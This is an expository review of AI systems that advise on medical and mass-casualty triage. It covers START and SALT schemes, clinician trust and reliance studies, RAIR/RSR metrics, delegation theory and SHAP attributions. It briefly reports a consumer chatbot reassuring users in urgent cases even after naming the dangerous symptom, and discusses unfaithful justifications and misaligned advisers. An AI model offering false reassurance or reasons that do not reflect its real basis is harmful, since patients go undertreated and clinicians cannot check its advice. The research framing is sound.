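# Explaining AI Treatment Recommendations to Clinicians in High-Stakes Triage

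## Triage decisions and the AI systems that advise on them

Triage means sorting patients by urgency and expected benefit to decide who is treated or evacuated first. Hospitals do it every day in emergency departments. Ambulance crews and military medics do it after a crash, an explosion or an earthquake, when casualties outnumber the people who can treat them. Researchers and companies have built software that proposes a triage category or a treatment for each patient, and many of these systems also display their reasons. Whether those reasons help depends partly on which kind of triage decision the clinician faces.

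### Triage in a hospital and at a disaster

In an emergency department, a nurse assesses each new arrival and assigns a level on a fixed scale. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), one of the most common scales, has five levels. According to Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues (2022) in *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, severity determines levels 1 and 2, while levels 3 to 5 depend on how much the department will have to do for the patient. For example, a man in cardiac arrest is a level 1, and someone with a sprained ankle who needs one X-ray is a level 4. The level determines the order in which patients are seen, though everyone in the waiting room will normally see a clinician eventually. The hard cases are at level 2, among patients who look stable but may not stay so. Bazyar and colleagues cite a study of 1,050 patients in Iran and one of 150 in the United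 States, in which ESI triage correctly identified only 53% and 57%, respectively, of the patients who belonged at that level.

A mass-casualty incident is an event in which medical needs exceed the available resources. According to *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*, the aim then changes from the best possible care for each patient to the best possible treatment for the greatest number. Responders need a triage scheme that is very quick and requires no equipment. The most familiar is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which takes 30 to 60 seconds per casualty.

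In a hypothetical coach crash, a responder asks everyone who can walk to cross the road and gives those who do green tags. One woman stays lying beside the overturned coach. The responder counts about 24 breaths a minute, which is under the limit of 30, and then checks her wrist for a pulse. There is none, so the responder tags her red and moves on without checking whether she can follow a simple command. If she had had a pulse and squeezed the responder's hand when asked, she would have been tagged yellow. If she had not been breathing, the responder would have opened her airway, then tagged her red if breathing returned and black if it did not. *START Triage* (Bond, 2011) teaches the same order of checks but omits the airway step.

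Whoever reaches the casualties next uses the colours to decide what to do. In the US health department's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, red means the casualty needs medical attention within minutes, or an hour at most, to survive. Yellow covers serious injuries that should not worsen much over several hours, and green covers minor ones. Black means the casualty is unlikely to survive given the injuries, the care available, or both, and should receive pain relief and palliative care.

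A newer American scheme, SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport), could give the same woman a different tag. The flowchart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* has the responder first control major bleeding and open the airway, then check whether she follows commands and assess her pulse, breathing and bleeding. Because her pulse is missing, the responder must also judge whether she is "likely to survive given current resources". She is tagged "immediate" if so and "expectant" if not, a category that SALT keeps separate from "dead". START would tag her red regardless of available resources, whereas her SALT tag depends on them and on the responder's estimate of her chances.

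### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage ranks a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and overtriage ranks a patient as more urgent. Undertriage can kill by delaying care, as when a woman with internal bleeding is given a yellow tag, for delayed treatment, and dies waiting. Overtriage in a quiet emergency department mostly wastes a bed and some staff time, but at a disaster it takes the surgeon away from another patient. The 2025 guideline update *Management of mass casualty incidents* cites evidence that both errors are associated with higher mortality among the critically injured.

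Estimates of how often START errs vary widely. Bazyar and colleagues report one pooled estimate in which responders put 73% of casualties in the right category, overtriaged 14% and undertriaged 10%, but the share correctly triaged in the underlying studies ranged from 27% to 99%. After a rail accident in California, START overtriaged 53% of 148 people and undertriaged 2%. In another study, of 125 subjects, it undertriaged 57%. Differences in casualties and settings must explain some of this variation. Differences in scoring probably contribute too, because researchers have not agreed on how to determine a casualty's correct category.

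A triage tool that catches more sick patients usually raises more false alarms too. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) projects that, per 10,000 emergency visits, AI assistance might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations. These projections rest on assumed thresholds, and nobody has observed the effects in patients. A hospital might accept this trade-off, but the commander of a disaster scene with two ambulances might not, so a threshold tuned for one setting can be wrong for the other.

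### Decisions that outcomes can check and decisions that divide experts

Suppose a system advises a medic to decompress the chest of a man with a stab wound by pushing a needle through the chest wall to release trapped air that is collapsing his lung and pressing on his heart. The advice is right if he has air under pressure in his chest, and his response to the needle, or a later scan or operation, will usually show whether he did. A useful explanation helps the medic tell good advice from bad by directing her to evidence she can verify on the spot, such as absent breath sounds on the right, falling oxygen saturation and a racing pulse. If she listens to both sides of the chest and hears air moving equally well, she has grounds to reject the advice before the needle goes in.

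Suppose two casualties are both salvageable and one helicopter seat is free. One will die within the hour without surgery and has perhaps an even chance with it. The other can wait somewhat longer and has a much better chance if she goes now. Two experienced trauma surgeons can agree on these estimates and still choose differently, because one prioritises the casualty with the least time left and the other prioritises the casualty most likely to survive. START classes both as red and doesn't rank casualties within a colour. The outcome won't settle the disagreement either, because even if the casualty who flies survives, nobody will learn what would have happened if the other had gone instead.

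In this second case, an explanation can show how the system weighed the competing considerations, though it cannot prove the choice correct. It can show, for instance, that the system put the better chance of survival ahead of the shorter time to death, so that the medic can see whether she would weigh them the same way. A list of vital signs would be nearly useless to her, because she already accepts those and needs to know whose priorities the choice follows.

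Real decisions often mix the two. The survival estimates in the helicopter decision can be checked, at least over many patients, and a medic may reject the advice because an estimate looks wrong. SALT also mixes them. *Development and validation of SALT Triage method* identifies two subjective steps in the scheme, one of them the line between green and yellow. The distinction still matters for measurement, because a researcher needs a right answer to call advice "wrong" or to compute the usual scores for appropriate reliance, RAIR and RSR.

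### Three types of advising system

Predictive models are the oldest and most common type. Developers fit a model to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. For a new patient, the model takes in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, age and perhaps the complaint, and returns a probability, such as the risk of needing intensive care. A threshold turns the probability into a category. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of such models in adult emergency departments and found an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted models had AUCs between 0.065 and 0.120 higher than the alternative.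 A model that ranks patients well overall may still not do better at the particular threshold where a nurse must act. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that the evidence does not yet establish that the models do better at that threshold or improve outcomes for patients.

Military versions use sensors on the body. *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* (Krygier, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes one that monitors each soldier's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen saturation, then computes a triage colour and a chance of survival. Medical staff at a monitoring centre see the colour and can view the soldier's electrocardiogram before they decide on evacuation.

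Language models read ordinary text, such as a nurse's notes, and write text back, so they can give reasons in sentences. Their results so far depend heavily on the task. Black Enterprise's *Emergency Room Study Reveals AI Outperformed Doctors* reports that researchers from Harvard, Stanford and a Boston hospital gave OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, the records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, it reached the exact or a near-correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 50% to 55% for physicians. But a correct diagnosis does not by itself determine who should be treated first, and ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, did much worse on a test of urgency. Mount Sinai researchers ran 60 patient scenarios through it in 960 interactions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, it undertriaged more than half of the cases that required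 emergency care. It handled clear emergencies such as stroke well but often reassured users in more complex cases, sometimes after identifying the dangerous symptom.

Algorithmic decision-makers go further and select an action, such as treating one casualty or evacuating another. Designers intend them for units whose medic is dead, absent or overwhelmed, as in the In the Moment programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A commander or medic may decide in advance whether to delegate, which means letting the system decide without a person reviewing each decision. Because these systems must choose even when experts disagree, their designers must decide whose judgement the system should reproduce.

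### What is in use in 2026

Hospitals already use the first type. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a system that nine pilot emergency departments in Shanghai were running by mid-2025. It pulls vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the text of the patient's complaint and recommends a level from I to IV to the triage nurse. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of another tool in routine use. Nurses using that tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This is stronger evidence than an AUC because it concerns what nurses did with the advice.

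Other deployments are peripheral to triage. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage phone line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. In a pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. In American emergency departments, AI mostly transcribes notes, automates workflow, reads images and monitors vital signs; Harden's *AI in Emergency Medicine* (August 2026) describes it as support for clinicians, who still make the decisions. Adoption has outpaced validation. Ashour and El-Banna want prospective trials at several hospitals and accuracy checks by patient group before these models enter routine care.

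Mass-casualty systems are at an earlier stage. A University of Maryland team won DARPA's three-year Triage Challenge, which ended in Texas in November 2026. The team's drones and robot dogs search for the wounded, estimate their vital signs and injuries, and place colour-coded markers on responders' tablets. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that the casualties were actors and manikins. In May 2026, US Army medics in Poland tested portable sensors with predictive software on simulated casualties, partly to learn whether soldiers would trust the devices in the field, according to *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Krygier and colleagues tested their evacuation system on healthy volunteers and on invented vital signs. None of these exercises can show how medics would respond to the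 advice when a real patient could die as a result.

### Trust, reliance and the kinds of explanation

Studies of these systems use several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The examples below all concern one casualty, a man with a thigh wound whom a system has marked red.

- *Trust* is a clinician's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. A medic who agrees that she can count on the tool trusts it, whatever she then does about the man with the thigh wound.
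- *Reliance* is what the clinician does: following or rejecting the advice. If she evacuates him first because of the red marker and the wound proves shallow, that is overreliance; if she ignores the marker and he was bleeding to death, that is underreliance.
- A *justification* is a statement of reasons for a recommendation, whether or not those reasons produced it. "Red: probable arterial bleeding" is a justification even if a programmer attached that line to every thigh wound.
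- A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, which the screen may show in full or in summary. For this man it might go through the site of the wound, the tourniquet and the pulse before it arrives at red.
- A *feature attribution* is a display of which inputs moved a predictive model's output and by how much. A bar chart might show that a systolic blood pressure of 84 raised his predicted risk of death by 15 percentage points and that his youth lowered it by two.
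- *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. If the screen gives low blood pressure as the only reason for the red marker, and the marker stays red when a tester enters a normal pressure, the explanation is unfaithful.

Trust and reliance can differ. A medic with forty casualties may follow a tool she distrusts because she has no time to question it, while a medic who trusts the tool may still overrule it often. Similarly, an explanation can report a model's reasons faithfully even when those reasons and the resulting advice are bad. The ChatGPT Health result shows why a clinician might still want to see the reasons. When the text named a dangerous symptom but the advice was to stay calm, an attentive reader had a chance to catch the error. A justification written to fit the advice would have removed that chance.

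### What triage staff want

Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues interviewed 14 primary care professionals, eight of them doctors, and 12 patients in two Swedish regions in early 2023 for *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (2025). All had used the same application, in which patients describe their symptoms in an automated chat. A Bayesian network updates the probability of each diagnosis as patients answer and produces a report for staff listing symptoms, urgency and possible diagnoses.

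Three things influenced trust. The first was the quality of patients' answers. Some patients skipped questions that seemed irrelevant, and one described being tempted to exaggerate to get onto the priority list, so staff wanted to confirm the answers before they believed the report. The second was whether the application agreed with clinical expertise. Staff found its reasoning too standardised for patients with complicated lives and illnesses. They thought its suggested diagnoses would be most useful to inexperienced colleagues, but that it took experience not to trust them blindly, so the colleagues who benefit most are also the least able to notice a wrong suggestion. The third was supervision. Staff wanted clear rules about who must read the report and act on it. One worried that a patient might write in the chat that he will kill himself tonight, and that nobody would open the report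 until the appointment.

So these professionals asked for reliable inputs and clear responsibilities at least as much as for better reasons. The setting limits how far this applies to triage, since it was primary care, with a single application and experienced volunteers, and nobody had to choose within a minute. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 emergency nurses in China in late 2025, who raised some of the same points. The nurses expected AI to relieve work pressure and were unsure where the boundaries of AI triage lay. Little has been written about time pressure itself. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, reviewed 33 papers, 15 of which discussed triage, and found that few discussed urgency or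 high stakes in depth. They argue that the two may even conflict, since urgency could justify looser standards for an AI system in some emergencies, while high stakes could call for stricter ones.

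## What an explanation should achieve and how to measure it

People disagree about whether a medical AI system must give reasons for its advice at all. If developers have shown that the advice is accurate, a hospital might reasonably ask how reading the reasons helps a medic.

### Whether proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy should come first. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out his case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before arguing against it. Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. The most accurate models are also often the hardest to interpret, so a hospital that insists on a simple model may miss more illness. London calls a blanket preference for simpler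 models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show what patients get in return.

Medical history gives this some support. Surgeons long continued the harmful practice of radical mastectomy because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. It took a series of trials to show that the theory was false.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee benefit to patients, because the benefit also depends on how clinicians respond. If clinicians avoid a black box (a system whose workings nobody can follow), patients don't benefit from its extra accuracy. Accuracy may also matter less than it seems for some tasks. A pathologist who wants software only to point out suspicious regions will examine those regions anyway, and may care more about why the software chose them. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that preferring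 the more accurate black box could itself be the lethal prejudice.

They are defending models that people can understand directly, however. They are much less confident about explanations that a second program generates afterwards for a black box, which only approximate the original model's calculations and often leave a lot out. For instance, highlighting part of a breast scan gives a physician who disagrees with the result little reason to change her mind. So a buyer can't use their argument to defend a system just because it prints reasons.

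In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than other patients. Hospitals had usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate. A triage nurse who followed the score would have made them wait. An accuracy figure wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the prediction fitted the records. If the nurses had been shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, most would have thought it looked wrong. But a developer could also have caught the fault by inspecting the model once, before anyone used it, so the case is stronger evidence for inspecting models than for showing the reasons for every patient's score.

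The argument for showing reasons case by case is that a medic with the final say must accept or reject each piece of advice, and she can't tell from an overall accuracy of 90% which tenth is wrong. But reasons help only if she can see some sign of an error. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person may learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can. If every error is random, the medic does best to follow the system every time if it outperforms her on average, and never if it doesn't.

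London's argument is weakest for contested decisions, such as who gets the only helicopter seat. Counting survivors across many such choices would measure the system's accuracy only if maximising survivors were the right aim, which is part of what the experts disagree about. The medic therefore has no accuracy figure to rely on, and she can object to the system's priorities only if she knows what they are.

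### Why higher trust is the wrong target

A vendor's report that clinicians trusted a system more, or followed it more often, once it gave reasons does not show that the reasons helped. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and its explanations make a medic 10 percentage points more likely to accept whatever it recommends. Over those 100 cases, she gains about eight right decisions and loses about two. Her accuracy improves even though the explanations have not made her any better at telling good advice from bad.

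*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no measurable difference between the effects on following right and wrong advice. In one comparison, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people recognise errors.

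An explanation should make clinicians more likely to accept correct advice without making them more likely to accept wrong advice, and ideally it should make them less likely to accept wrong advice. Evaluations should report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice separately, because a single average can hide a worse result on one behind a better result on the other.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues supply the two numbers. Their method requires each participant to decide alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the advice matches the first decision, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. The other four give two ratios:

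RAIR = (first wrong, AI right, switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases first wrong, AI right)

RSR = (first right, AI wrong, kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases first right, AI wrong)

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Scoring 1 on both would require perfectly distinguishing the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal because random errors make it unattainable. Recording the first decision also matters ethically because it distinguishes a medic who gave up the right answer on the AI's advice from one who would have been wrong anyway.

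In their experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by a feature attribution method. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR did not clearly change, at 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it. So explanations can improve one ratio without clearly lowering the other, at least when the task is unhurried and mistakes harm no one.

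In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance (RAIR) than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance (RSR) than no explanation. Both effects were very uncertain, with plausible sizes ranging from about one percentage point or less to more than 20. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar trade-off among physicians who believed that a cited source supported the AI's answer.

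Doctors can also rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after AI advice. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10.0%. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 85.6%. The 139 corrected errors minus the 82 abandoned right answers give a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 decisions, which matches the reported improvement in accuracy of about one percentage point. An explanation that only persuaded these doctors to follow the AI might have raised their accuracy further, since they ignored good advice in 1,245 cases and resisted bad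 advice in 487.

### A worked drill

A hypothetical drill shows how accuracy can improve while patient outcomes worsen. A medic makes 200 decisions, each between two options, such as evacuating a casualty now or later, and an instructor knows the right answer to each.

The medic's first decision is wrong in 60 of the 200 cases, and the AI is right in 45 of those. The AI is wrong in 20 of the 140 cases that she first gets right. In the other 135 cases they agree, on the right answer in 120 and on the wrong answer in 15. She never changes an answer that the AI confirms, so the advice can alter the result only in the 65 cases where they disagree.

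| Result | Advice without explanations | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 45 (RAIR) | 27 (60%) | 36 (80%) |
| Right answers kept, out of 20 (RSR) | 12 (60%) | 7 (35%) |
| Right answers abandoned | 8 | 13 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 200 | 159 (79.5%) | 163 (81.5%) |
| Final agreement with the AI, out of 200 | 170 (85%) | 184 (92%) |

With explanations, the medic corrects nine more errors but abandons five more right answers, a net gain of four correct decisions. Judged by accuracy alone, this would be a success, even though the medic abandons more right answers.

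If each right answer she abandons does three times as much harm as each corrected error prevents, the explanations add six units of harm, because the nine extra corrections prevent nine units and the five extra abandoned answers cause 15. The harms could differ this much if most of the abandoned answers had identified a bleeding casualty, while most of the corrected errors had been overtriage on a quiet day. If the ratio were 1.8 instead of three, the explanations would neither increase nor reduce total harm.

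The same weights can be used to compare the AI's advice with no advice. Without explanations, the advice prevents 27 units of harm and causes 24, for a net benefit of three. With explanations, it prevents 36 and causes 39, so the casualties would have been better off if the medic had never seen it. If she had followed the AI every time, she would have made 165 correct decisions, more than in either condition, but with a net harm of 15 units. Because the ranking of the options depends on the weights, a tester has to set them before looking at the results.

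### Other measures of reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Ten used RAIR and RSR or close variants. Two used a "dominance" approach, which keeps all eight combinations and classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental. The other ten used an older approach that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance and every rejection of right advice as underreliance. By that count, the medic in the drill over-relies in 23 of the 35 cases of wrong advice when she sees no explanations and in 28 when she does. But both figures include the 15 cases in which she had already made the same mistake herself, so the AI misled her in only eight cases without explanations and 13 with them. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so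 even a well-chosen measure has mostly been used on people without relevant expertise.

Agreement rates are easy to collect because a deployed system can log them even when the right answer is unknown, but they don't show whether clinicians were right to agree. In the drill, agreement rises from 85% to 92%, and the same rise could have come entirely from better decisions or entirely from worse ones. The switch rate, which is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice, has the same weakness. Both measures can still warn of a problem. If a hospital's nurses suddenly begin agreeing with a tool 99% of the time, someone should check whether they are still assessing the patients.

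Decision time is also ambiguous. A medic may decide faster because an explanation pointed her to the right evidence or because she stopped looking for any. In mass-casualty triage, though, delay matters in itself. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read adds almost seven minutes across 40 casualties, enough for a responder using START to triage at least six more people. Testers should therefore report decision time alongside RAIR and RSR and treat added time as a disadvantage.

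In trust questionnaires, clinicians rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", one of the four that Schemmer and colleagues used. The answers can help predict whether staff will adopt a system but can't show whether they will use it well.

### Comparing people with the best achievable result

RAIR and RSR don't measure how well anyone could have done with the evidence available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, human judgement and advice, and always makes the best use of them.

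Guo and colleagues start from a contradiction in the usual case-by-case definition of reliance, which the drill also shows. With explanations, the medic makes 13 errors by giving up a right answer and nine by rejecting good advice, so she seems to overrely on the AI. Yet she would have made more correct decisions by following it every time, which suggests underreliance. They resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well that person chooses when to follow it.

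Their *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the AI's answer. In the drill, this is 35 of 65 (54%) without explanations and 49 of 65 (75%) with them. The *baseline* is the result of the better of two fixed policies, always trusting oneself or always trusting the AI. Here it is 165 correct decisions. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's result. It would be 185 if the evidence at the scene always revealed who was right, because both are wrong in 15 cases. Human and AI together could therefore add at most 20 correct decisions to the baseline.

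The shortfall from the benchmark splits into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Someone who followed the AI in exactly 35 disagreements, and chose those 35 perfectly, would make 175 correct decisions. The medic without explanations makes 159, so she loses ten decisions to reliance loss and 16 to discrimination loss. With explanations, the corresponding perfect score is 181 and she makes 163, so she loses four to reliance loss and 18 to discrimination loss. The explanations moved her closer to the right level of reliance but left her slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI.

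Because this method scores outcomes by their value, it can also account for some errors being worse than others. If abandoning a right answer does three times as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevents, the medic should switch only when the AI is more than 75% likely to be right. In the drill, the AI is right in 45 of 65 disagreements, or 69%. She should keep her own answer unless something about the casualty raises that probability above 75%, and a useful explanation would point out any such feature.

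Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation made from the patient's data and the AI's output would not change what their ideal decision-maker does, since she already has both. Such an explanation can help only by making up for human limits, for example when a tired medic has overlooked a vital sign. Their benchmark is hard to use in practice because a researcher can calculate it only with a known right answer and a good model of what the evidence reveals, and neither is available at a disaster scene.

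### Why trust and reliance diverge

Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study rated their trust in the AI about the same without explanations (4.45 out of 7) as with them (4.40), but the explanations appeared to make them more willing to accept correct advice. Researchers who used only a trust questionnaire would have missed this apparent effect.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they would rely on an AI with how far they agreed with its advice. It found a moderate positive correlation (r = 0.425), with people's answers accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who used the explanations reported more reliance on the system, while people who used the underlying evidence reported less. These differences were small, but they suggest a risk in choosing designs by questionnaire, since the design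 that scores best may lead fewer people to check the evidence.

The gap has several causes. Medics usually answer a questionnaire about the system in general, after the session, while their reliance depends on the casualty in front of them. It also depends on their self-confidence. A medic may overrule a system she trusts because she is sure that a pulse is absent, or follow one she doubts because she has never treated a blast injury. Workload, perceived risk and whether she has anyone else to ask also affect her reliance.

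A clinician's confidence in her own judgment can also mislead her, because people often misjudge their own abilities. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue in *Who Should I Trust* that good calibration needs two estimates for each case: how likely the AI is to be right, and how likely the person is. An expert who is 90% likely to be right should give little weight to an AI that is 60% likely to be right, but a novice who would do no better than chance should follow it. Ma and colleagues estimated both figures for people predicting strangers' incomes, then used them to decide how to present the AI's advice. In an experiment with 293 participants, their designs led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. Most questionnaire measures showed no significant difference between the groups.

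Clinicians' behaviour is better evidence than their trust scores of whether an explanation works. Trust scores are still worth collecting, because a mismatch between the two can reveal a problem such as overwork.

### When no answer is correct

Researchers can't compute RAIR or RSR for the helicopter decision because it has no agreed right answer. They could treat the majority view of an expert panel as the right answer, but the scores would then measure agreement with the panel. A medic who knowingly took the minority view would appear to have made a mistake.

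Researchers can also measure alignment and delegation preference. An alignment score compares the system's choices with a particular person's choices or decision profile. If a trusted surgeon and a system each choose between the same 50 pairs of casualties and match on 42, the simplest score is 84%. Delegation preference is whether clinicians would let a given system or colleague make such decisions for them.

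An alignment score measures how closely a system's choices match a person's, and that person may be wrong. A system built to match a surgeon who consistently underestimates older patients' chances will underestimate them too. The score also depends on the scenarios. The eight mismatches might be near-ties or every case involving a child. Two deciders can also make the same choice for different reasons and then disagree in a new situation. If one sends a young woman first because she is more likely to survive, and the other because she is young, nobody will notice the difference until the younger casualty is also less likely to survive.

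Clinicians who prefer to delegate a decision to a system may do so because the system deserves it, because its choices feel familiar, or because they would rather not carry the responsibility. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which examines how people choose between AI advisers when no single answer is correct, cites earlier evidence that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A medic who sees a system choose as she would may therefore examine its reasons less closely, so a high delegation preference could partly reflect reduced scrutiny.

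Researchers can test whether an explanation informed a medic by asking her which priority decided the recommendation, then asking her to predict what the system would do if one detail changed. If she can't, she hasn't learned from the explanation whose priorities she would be accepting by following the recommendation.

### When to delegate to an imperfectly aligned system

Even a perfect alignment score wouldn't settle whether to delegate. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that the decision depends on three properties of the system: accuracy (how good its beliefs about the situation are), alignment (how closely its aims match those of the person delegating), and reach (which decisions and actions are open to it). A system that follows forty casualties' vital signs at once has greater reach than a medic who can examine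 only one casualty at a time.

The conditions for handing over every possible decision are extremely strict. Even if a system's aims match the medic's exactly, she must be able to defer to all its estimates. Formally, for any quantity X and any threshold t, if she learns only that the system's expectation of X is at least t, her own expectation of X must then be at least t. For example, if she learns only that the system puts a man's chance of survival at 60% or more, she must then put it at 60% or more herself. If the aims may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that she must also see the system as almost perfectly aligned with her. They conclude that real systems will rarely meet these conditions.

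Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. The medic considers the range of problems she expects and judges how bad each wrong choice would be by her own values. If she and the system would handle the same problems, she should delegate when the system's expected loss is no greater than hers. If the system would handle different problems because of its reach, she must also consider how much good each of them would do, since the system might make more mistakes and still do more good.

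One of their examples shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 points on average. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't contain before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would bring her about 2.33 points. But Bob values each outcome either 4 points more or 3 points less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens boxes that she would leave shut if she had his information, and leaves shut boxes that she would open. With him in charge, she gets about 1.92 points. His information adds about 0.33 points to her average and his misalignment subtracts about 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If his information were slightly better or his aims slightly closer to hers, she should let him decide.

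By the same reasoning, a medic might let a system assign START colours, where the rules are fixed and faster assessment helps everyone, but keep the helicopter decision for herself. Whether to delegate also depends on the alternative. If the only medic is unconscious, a system with somewhat different priorities could easily do better than an untrained soldier.

The framework assumes that both parties reason consistently and maximise expected value, which neither tired medics nor neural networks reliably do. Applying it also requires estimates of accuracy and alignment. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trying it repeatedly and observing the results, but they accept that this works less well as the stakes rise. In mass-casualty triage, most of that learning would have to come from simulated casualties.

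## Explaining the output of a predictive model: studies with clinicians

A medic who makes the final decision herself has to judge each recommendation as it arrives. When a predictive model makes the recommendation, the explanation is usually a feature attribution, a heat map over an image, or a set of similar past patients. In experiments with doctors and nurses, the effects of these explanations have ranged from better decisions to worse ones.

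### How a feature attribution works

Suppose a simplified model predicts a casualty's risk of death from two inputs, systolic blood pressure and heart rate. Its average prediction across past patients is 10%. For a man with a pressure of 84 and a heart rate of 130, it predicts 40%. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the 30-point difference.

A common method, Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), adds the man's readings one at a time. To get a prediction from his blood pressure alone, the software keeps his reading of 84, fills in heart rates from past patients and averages the model's predictions. Suppose this gives 24%, and the same procedure with only his heart rate gives 16%. Each input's share depends on which one the software adds first, so SHAP averages the shares over every possible order.

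| Order | Points from blood pressure | Points from heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 24 − 10 = 14 | 40 − 24 = 16 |
| Heart rate first | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 19 | 11 |

The medic sees two bars, 19 points for low blood pressure and 11 for a fast heart rate, which bring the starting 10% to 40%. In general, an input's attribution is the average of v(S with the input) − v(S) over all orders of adding the inputs, where S is the set of inputs already added and v(S) is the average prediction from those inputs alone. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software uses shortcuts to calculate the average or samples some of the orders.

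The bars don't show how the two signs interact. Low pressure alone adds 14 points and a fast heart rate alone adds six, but together they add 30. The other ten points come from the combination, which would make a medic think of shock from blood loss, but SHAP splits them equally between the two bars. The bars also depend on the comparison group. If the software compared the man with trauma casualties whose average prediction was 30%, the two bars would add up to only ten points.

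Most importantly, the chart doesn't show whether the prediction is right. If the cuff has slipped and the man's true pressure is 124, the chart still shows 19 points for low pressure. If the model's developers fitted it to patients unlike him and 40% is far too high, the bars still add up to 40. The bars don't show causes either, so a drug that raised his pressure wouldn't necessarily cut his risk by 19 points. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that "explanation" in this field generally concerns "how a model works, not how the world works".

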